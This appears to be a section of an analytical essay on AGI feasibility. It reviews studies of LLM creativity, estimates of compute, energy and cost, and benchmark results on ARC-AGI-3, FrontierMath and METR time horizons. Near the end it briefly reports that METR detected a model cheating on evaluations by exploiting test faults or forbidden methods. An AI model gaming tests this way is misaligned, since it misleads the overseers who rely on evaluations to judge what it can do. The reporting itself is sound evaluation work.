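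Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave both tests to 14 language models. They found no sign that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months, and GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies. On the Alternative Uses Task, every model outscored the average person, but only 0.28 per cent of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10 per cent of human answers.

These two results can both be true, as an example shows. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the top tenth starts at 1.28. A model with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would beat the average person, but only about 0.35 per cent of its answers would reach the top tenth. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.8, nearly 9 per cent would. A model can therefore fall short of creative people because its answers vary too little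 in quality, even if they are good on average. Haase and colleagues also found that the same model could give both poor and original answers to the same prompt, so a study that collects only one answer may be misleading.

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They compared several models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. Some models scored above the human average, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. Most of the models in these two studies are old, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of autumn 2026.

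The wider literature is mixed. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes an analysis of 115 comparisons from 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025. The analysis found no general advantage for AI. Some of the experiments compared models with professionals such as designers, and others with students or people recruited online, so the result can depend on which people are chosen for the comparison.

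All these results count against the claim that machines can't produce combinations that people find original, but they provide much less evidence about discovery. A program that picks ten nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well on the Divergent Association Task too, and nobody would expect it to write a novel. Participants who propose uses for a paperclip also don't have to build what they propose.

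Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested a task closer to real work in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited 49 language technology researchers to write one research proposal each, and had a system based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a similar style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts supplied 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers rated the AI proposals slightly less feasible, but that difference was not significant.

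The comparison was a little unfair to the people. Most had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had ever had. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers to carry out. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

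The first study is evidence against Cropley's claim that language models always produce something average, at least for novelty. The second shows how easily reviewers can overrate an untried idea. It is the better test of creativity, which requires value as well as novelty. But it involved only 43 projects and a model from 2024. It shows that the model's ideas were weaker than they looked, which doesn't rule out a language model producing a good one.

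### Open problems and claimed discoveries

Many AI systems now do extremely well on hard problems with known answers. Unsolved problems are a better test of originality, because the system can't have read the solution. In September 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, published its FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 open problems. The set is named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open questions. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in a run with a fixed budget.

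Solving two of 68 problems is a success rate of only 3 per cent, but it would be impressive for most mathematicians. If the solutions are new, they refute the claim that a machine can never produce anything new. They don't show that a machine can transform a field, because a new proof may use familiar methods in a way that nobody had tried. They also don't meet Deutsch's condition, because people chose the problems.

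A problem may also be called open only because its solution has been overlooked. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in papers he didn't know about. The search was useful, but the model had not solved the problems itself.

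On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it hasn't released, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. If even a few of the important results are correct and new, they will be much stronger evidence than two Erdős problems.

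Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that results without such a proof could contain errors. The manuscripts were published a day ago, and refereeing them thoroughly will take much longer. A single referee who spent a week on each would need nearly 14 years.

Even a proof that Lean accepts needs some human review, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone set out to prove Goldbach's conjecture but accidentally defined "prime" so that every odd number counted. Lean would then accept the trivial proof that any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters.

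A dispute has begun over who made a discovery in biology. Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because "helped" covers a wide range of contributions. To judge Claude's originality, we would need to know what it suggested that the researchers hadn't told it. Until we know that, the case is weak evidence against any form of the claim that creativity is special to people.

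Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that weren't yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on one of the questions.

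This is evidence that a system can run experiments competently and still not produce research that experts accept. It bears most directly on Deutsch's view, since good research requires someone to notice what needs explaining and to criticise their own guesses. But two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please. People also chose the agents' questions, so the study didn't test whether the agents could find a problem worth working on.

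## Estimates of the computing power, energy and money required

Some critics argue that AGI is infeasible in practice because it would need more computing power, energy or money than people could provide. They estimate how much of one of these resources an AGI would need and how much people could supply, then compare the two.

Most of these estimates count FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers measure the speed of hardware in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP.

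Any estimate of the need assumes some way of building the machine. Suppose that building an AGI by method m takes C_m FLOP, and that people can supply S. AGI is out of reach only if

min C_m > S,

where the minimum is over all possible methods. If one method needs 10^30 FLOP, the cheapest method needs 10^30 or less, which doesn't help the critic. To rule out AGI as such, the critic has to show that no method could need less than some very large amount. That is much harder, because nobody can list the methods that people haven't invented yet.

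### How much computing a brain does

Many estimates start from the human brain, because we know it is intelligent enough. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods.

The approach he trusts most estimates the computing power needed to reproduce the signals between neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that a brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If a signal crosses each synapse about once a second, and a computer needs one FLOP to reproduce its effect, the total is 10^15 FLOP per second. All three numbers are uncertain. If each signal took 100 FLOP to reproduce, the total would be 10^17. With a tenth as many synapses and one signal every ten seconds, it would be 10^13.

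Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

The brain's energy use provides a rough check on the highest estimates. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature, so a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each step of its computing erases at least one bit, it can't take more than that many steps a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more.

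By these estimates, computers were already fast enough in 2020. A graphics chip that performed 10^14 FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so ten of them reached Carlsmith's central figure for about $100,000. But a computer also needs enough memory and has to move data quickly. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Its creator didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

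Carlsmith also points out that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary. A builder can therefore use his estimates as evidence that the hardware is sufficient, but they don't set the minimum a critic would need to argue that it isn't. They also apply only if someone has the right software.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Developers usually create the software by training it, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computing to train as to label one picture. In 2020, his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that such AI would probably need roughly human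 intelligence. Her estimates are known as biological anchors.

The lowest treats a human childhood and youth as the training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Developers passed this figure long ago. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equal to the computation in 500 such lifetimes.

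If existing methods needed only as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime, developers would already have built an AGI. Agüera y Arcas would say that they have, but most people in the debate think that today's systems still lack something. One likely reason is that people learn much more from each example. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 350 million words in 10^9 seconds. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 30,000 times as much text. (People also learn from what they see and do, so the comparison overstates their advantage a little.) If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the brain shows that some learning method works with 10^24 FLOP, but nobody knows how to specify that method.

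A newborn brain also has a structure that evolution shaped. To include this, Cotra estimated the computing done by every nervous system in evolutionary history: 10^16 seconds, times 10^20 animals alive at any moment, times 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal. The result is 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 human lifetimes. (Astral Codex Ten's later article on the subject prints 10^45, but the three factors multiply to 10^41.)

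The figure is high because it includes every animal that ever had neurons. Nearly all of them were tiny worms, and most were not our ancestors. An engineer may also need fewer attempts than random mutation did, as Turing hoped. So 10^41 is probably far more than a builder needs, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, everyone who makes this calculation lives on one of those planets, and a typical success would take much more computation.

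Cotra made several estimates between these extremes, based on neural networks. She assumed a network that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, in case engineered systems are less efficient than the brain. At 10 FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the network), it would have about 10^15 parameters. She extrapolated from earlier training runs to estimate that training would take 10^30 FLOP for a task with quick feedback. For tasks with slower feedback, such as running a company, she multiplied this by a thousand or a million. In another estimate, she treated the information in the human genome as the parameters.

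| Anchor | Total FLOP | Cotra's weight | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% | $10 million |
| Neural network, quick feedback | 10^30 | 20% | $10 trillion |
| Neural network, slower feedback | 10^33 | 30% | $10 quadrillion |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | $10 quadrillion |
| Neural network, very slow feedback | 10^36 | 15% | $10^19 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | $10^24 |

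The last column uses the 2020 price from Astral Codex Ten, a dollar for 10^17 FLOP. The weights listed there add up to 90 per cent. Ten quadrillion dollars is more than a century of the world's economic output in 2020, so Cotra's answer depended on how quickly the price would fall. Her median date was 2052.

Estimates that differ by a factor of 10^17 are a weak basis for concluding that AGI is infeasible or that it is close. They also assume a particular way of building it, which Cold Takes, a blog by Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, describes as brute-force trial and error. The blog adds that people almost certainly won't build transformative AI that way. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a spaceship has to be as big as the Moon.

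### How fast training gets cheaper

The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls as researchers find better methods. Cotra's main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the computing needed to match one image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a harder goal, and assumed a halving every two to three years.

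*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) identifies this as Cotra's most damaging mistake, using later estimates from Epoch AI. Efficiency improved about threefold a year, and the raw computing used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. Together, these made "effective" computing grow 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's figures had implied 3.6-fold. Over six years, her rate gives growth by a factor of about 2,200, and the later estimates give about 1.5 million.

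The choice of rate makes a large difference to any claim about how much is still missing. Take Cotra's figure of 10^30 FLOP, which assumes the methods of 2020, and compare it with Grok 4's training run five years later:

- At 1.3-fold progress a year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were worth about 2 × 10^27 in 2020 terms, so the run was 540 times too small.
- At Hernandez and Brown's rate, it was about 150 times too small.
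- At threefold progress a year, it was only eight times too small.

Researchers infer algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years, which differ in size and data as well as in method. If the developers with the best methods also have the most computers, it is hard to tell how much the methods and the computers each contributed. Astral Codex Ten reports that measured progress can also vary tenfold depending on the task, and is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

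Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023. Using Epoch AI's rates in it moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. But better rates are not evidence that any of the anchors was right. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, more effective computing may help researchers look for it, but the model can't predict when they will find it.

### Is there an energy barrier?

A brain uses about 20 watts, which over 10^9 seconds is 2 × 10^10 joules, or about 5.6 megawatt-hours. The largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). At full power, it uses that much energy in about 21 seconds.

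The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no physical law requires more than that for human intelligence. An argument that artificial general intelligence would need too much energy can therefore only be about particular kinds of hardware or software. But the brain's low power use doesn't show that a computer could use energy as efficiently.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that present-day chips pose "a significant if not insurmountable barrier" to any AGI. They calculate the power a superintelligence would need as

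E = E_brain × f × G × s,

where E_brain is the power of one brain, f is how much less efficient a computer is, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, and s is how far it must surpass them.

For f, Stiefel and Coggan use a detailed simulation by the Blue Brain Project. To simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons, a supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it at the same speed would take 2.7 gigawatts. They put the brain's power consumption at 12 watts and conclude that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient. (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, so their figure is four times too large.) They then multiply by 30,000, because the simulation ran that much slower than a real brain, and get f = 2.7 × 10^13.

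If G is 8 billion people and s is 3 (a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's), the power needed is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. A machine that had to surpass only one person would still need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Nearly all of this comes from f, which measures the resources needed to simulate a brain in biological detail. An AGI doesn't have to do that, as Rapaport argued, and doing the brain's job may take far fewer resources. A program that simulated the physics of every transistor in a pocket calculator would use vastly more energy to multiply two numbers than the calculator does.

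Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they think that leaving out the biological detail would save a factor of only about 1,000. Suppose they are right. With that saving, the arithmetic corrected, and a machine that only has to equal one person, their equation gives

12 × (2.25 × 10^8) × 30,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8.1 × 10^10 watts.

This is 81 gigawatts, about 7 per cent of American capacity. It would be an absurdly expensive employee, but the country could power it.

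Carlsmith's estimates lead to much lower figures. Stiefel and Coggan report that Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, performed 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP per second takes about 12.5 kilowatts, which costs $1.25 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even 10^21 FLOP per second would take 12.5 gigawatts, the power used by 13 sites the size of Colossus 2.

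The gap between 12.5 kilowatts and 81 gigawatts depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking. Stiefel and Coggan say that simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", because real ones process information in their branches, proteins and genes. Real neurons do all this, but much of it may only keep the cell alive or make up for unreliable parts, and neuroscientists haven't settled how much a machine would have to reproduce. Stiefel and Coggan simply assume that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, and they don't count success at a task such as writing as evidence against their view.

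In their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan claimed that the energy use of present chips "will prevent" a superintelligence. In the published version, they call one highly unlikely in the foreseeable future but not impossible in principle, and suggest building computers from organic molecules. Their argument is therefore about semiconductor chips.

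### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for getting large models to run on less hardware. In a forum comment under the name tim_dettmers, he argued that engineers will never match the brain's computing density, because silicon packed that tightly would overheat. This alone is no obstacle to AGI, because a data centre can be much larger than a brain. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers argues more broadly that hardware has nearly stopped improving.

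He starts with data movement. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers from memory, and that has improved more slowly. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second but fetch only about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it has to perform roughly 300 operations on every byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. A language model that writes for a single user performs about one, which leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can fetch part of the model once and use it for all of them.

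Dettmers says the performance per dollar of graphics chips peaked around 2018. Since then, he argues, the gains have come from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and numbers stored in fewer bits. Chips went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, which can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. He expects the gains from arranging chips better in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

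Each improvement in a model takes more computing than the last. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curves, prediction error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing used in training. Cutting the error by 10 per cent therefore takes about eight times as much computing, and each further 10 per cent cut takes about eight times as much again. Better chips used to offset much of the added cost. Dettmers says that without further chip improvements the cost grows exponentially, and in December 2025 he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

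Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego and the company Together AI, published a reply within days. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' computing capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10 per cent. Training with 4-bit numbers could bring further savings. Fu adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips could produce.

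Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but it is limited. Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to a perfect 100 per cent would multiply useful computing by five, and if 4-bit training doubled it again, the total gain would be tenfold. At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, developers would use up that gain in less than two years. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, claims that its method of 4-bit training can match the accuracy of training with longer numbers. Fu could be right that developers have hardly begun to use 4-bit training, and Dettmers could also be right that it is the last of the one-off gains.

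The larger problem with Dettmers's argument is that he estimates how much computing power developers will have but not how much AGI would require. Even if scaling stops in 2027, AGI is out of reach only if it requires more than they will have by then. He comes closest to addressing the requirement when he says the transformer is nearly the best possible design for the hardware. He may be right about how efficiently it moves data, but another design could learn more from the same data.

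His definition of AGI is also stricter than the usual one, because it requires a machine to do physical work. He says that data for training robots are too expensive to collect, and that solving many of the open problems in robotics, such as folding laundry, isn't worth much money. The low financial return may be a good reason not to build a laundry robot, but it doesn't affect whether a machine could do a lawyer's intellectual work.

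Dettmers's own research shows that better software can greatly improve a model's results without making the model bigger. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes his attempts to get a small language model to fix bugs in real programs. At first it solved almost none of them. It often miscopied the names of functions, so he added software that looked for the nearest real name, and the success rate rose to 7 per cent. Ensuring that the model's commands ended properly raised it to 14 per cent, and further changes took it to 24 per cent. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model, scored 25 per cent at the time.

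By the time the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, they agreed on much. Both thought AI agents were already useful, and they discussed designs that go beyond the standard transformer.

### How long scaling can continue

Epoch AI made a detailed estimate of the supply in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is 400 times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. It gave a range for each constraint:

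- **Power:** 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, if developers spread the run over several sites.
- **Chips:** 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.
- **Data:** 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, counting images, video and synthetic data as well as text.
- **Delays in passing data between chips:** 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP.

These estimates are two years old, but power still looks like a tight constraint. A 946-megawatt site could power about 680,000 chips if each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip could perform 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at Fu's 20 per cent utilisation, together they would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Newer chips perform more computation per watt, but developers would still need a combination of larger sites, longer runs and better use of the chips to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

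Data may run short too. In the usual approach to training language models, the amount of data should grow with the square root of the computing power, so 400 times the computing power calls for 20 times the data. Developers have already used much of the good text on the public internet. They can generate more with their own models, which works well in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how well this works in subjects where answers can't be checked easily.

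Spending has so far kept pace. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' capital spending was $410 billion in 2025 and would rise 77 per cent, to about $725 billion, under their plans for 2026. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (July 2026). Most of this money isn't for training runs, since the companies also need computers to serve their customers.

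Growth of 77 per cent a year can't last, because it would take the four companies' spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, roughly 6 per cent of what the world now produces in a year. Unless AI brings in enormous revenue by then, investors will stop funding the growth, and some experts expect scaling to slow well before that.

A slowdown would matter most to a builder who plans to reach AGI by enlarging today's language models. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, effective computing power would still grow tenfold about every two years without any new hardware. But researchers need computers to test their ideas, so efficiency gains might slow too. A builder trying to discover a method that learns from as little data as a person does would depend much less on new data centres.

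## What tests of working systems show

People have to test a working machine to find out how well it performs, because estimates of computing power can't show this.

One success can refute the claim that no machine can do a certain task. For example, a machine that learns an unfamiliar game without instructions disproves the claim that no machine can, as long as the game really was unfamiliar. A failure proves much less, because a claim of impossibility covers every machine anyone might build, and the test covered only one.

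Successes can't prove generality either. A system that would fail 3 per cent of the tasks in a large collection still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 tasks picked at random, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. So a perfect score on 100 tasks doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent, and it gives no information about kinds of task outside the collection.

### Games without instructions

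In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems). The tasks are small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first, and people can solve all of them. The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the machine took with the median among people who completed it.

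ARC Prize reported in the April revision of its technical paper that the best score on the benchmark at the March release was 0.50 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same kind of conditions. It scored 99.9 per cent with different software around the model.

These results refute the claim that no machine can learn an unfamiliar game from experience alone. They also disprove ARC Prize's expectation before the release that machines might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

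### What the harness contributes

A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately simple and the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

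OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much this matters for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the two settings changed, so the lower score understated what the model could do.

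Astra shows the same effect. On the Standard harness its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it did. On the Provider Adapter its score never fell below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning turned off. So most of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent probably comes from memory rather than difficulty understanding the games.

Which score matters depends on the question. Comparing two companies' models requires the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. If the question is whether a machine can do the task at all, the 99.9 per cent score matters, because a builder can include good memory software. The Provider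 Adapter contains no hints about the games.

ARC Prize keeps the simpler test because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that even the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the public games. People can solve every game, but that doesn't mean each person solves every game efficiently.

Harnesses can also give a model much more than memory. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and for a maze game with moving guards it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, and its human testers had no such tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the developers' own harness and 30.16 per cent with the standard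 one. The developers ran this test themselves to promote their product, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's measurements.

The March score of 0.50 per cent was low partly because of a real weakness, since scores on the Standard harness later rose a long way, but the testers may also have lowered it by making the systems forget. The score therefore does not prove a deep inability to learn, though a sceptic could easily have read it that way.

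### FrontierMath

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose definite answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 98 per cent.

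The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty answers in the old set could have lowered a model's score. But even if Tier 4 was as faulty as the rest, and the best model of 2025 had really solved every faulty problem, its true score would still have been below 50 per cent, so corrections can't account for most of the rise.

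The size of the models' improvement is harder to measure. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. A small gain in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Astra is better at these problems than the models of 2025, but "twenty times better" has no clear meaning. These problems also have known answers. Astra solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems.

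### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to give the scores a more meaningful unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For o3, a leading model of early 2025, this was about 110 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and may have doubled faster since 2024.

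A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in five minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in two hours.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

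P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose that β is 1 and h is 12 hours. The model then succeeds 80 per cent of the time when t/h is one quarter, so its 80 per cent horizon is three hours. Its 99 per cent horizon is about seven minutes. If success falls more gradually with length, so that β is one half, the 80 per cent horizon shrinks to 45 minutes. Because the model sometimes fails short tasks, it meets a high standard of reliability only on tasks much shorter than the longest ones it sometimes completes.

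An employer would usually care more about the higher standard. If a model must get all ten stages of a job right without anyone checking, a success rate of 50 per cent per stage gives it about one chance in 1,000 of completing the job, and 80 per cent gives it about one in nine.

### Why the latest horizons are unreliable

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological-anchor estimates and now works at METR, had a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concludes that her forecast was much too low.

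But she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would take. The model could also do nearly all the tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. If a model passes almost every task up to 16 hours, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 fit the results about equally well. METR's page of published estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

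Estimates of shorter time horizons have held up better. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

A system can also pass a test by cheating, and such a pass isn't evidence that it can do the task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. Its estimate of Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

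METR has since turned to harder and less tidy work. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including training a small language model quickly on a limited budget and judging arguments about concepts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially on the longer tasks, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training a model for such work is hard because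 a computer can't easily check the answers, and nobody may know for months whether a research direction was a good choice.

The same limit affects measurements of how fast models improve. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the underlying index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

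### Research tasks inside a company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at the work of the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

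These rates are well below what METR's figures might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real jobs, because tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He adds that the gap has been growing, because at 80 per cent reliability OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

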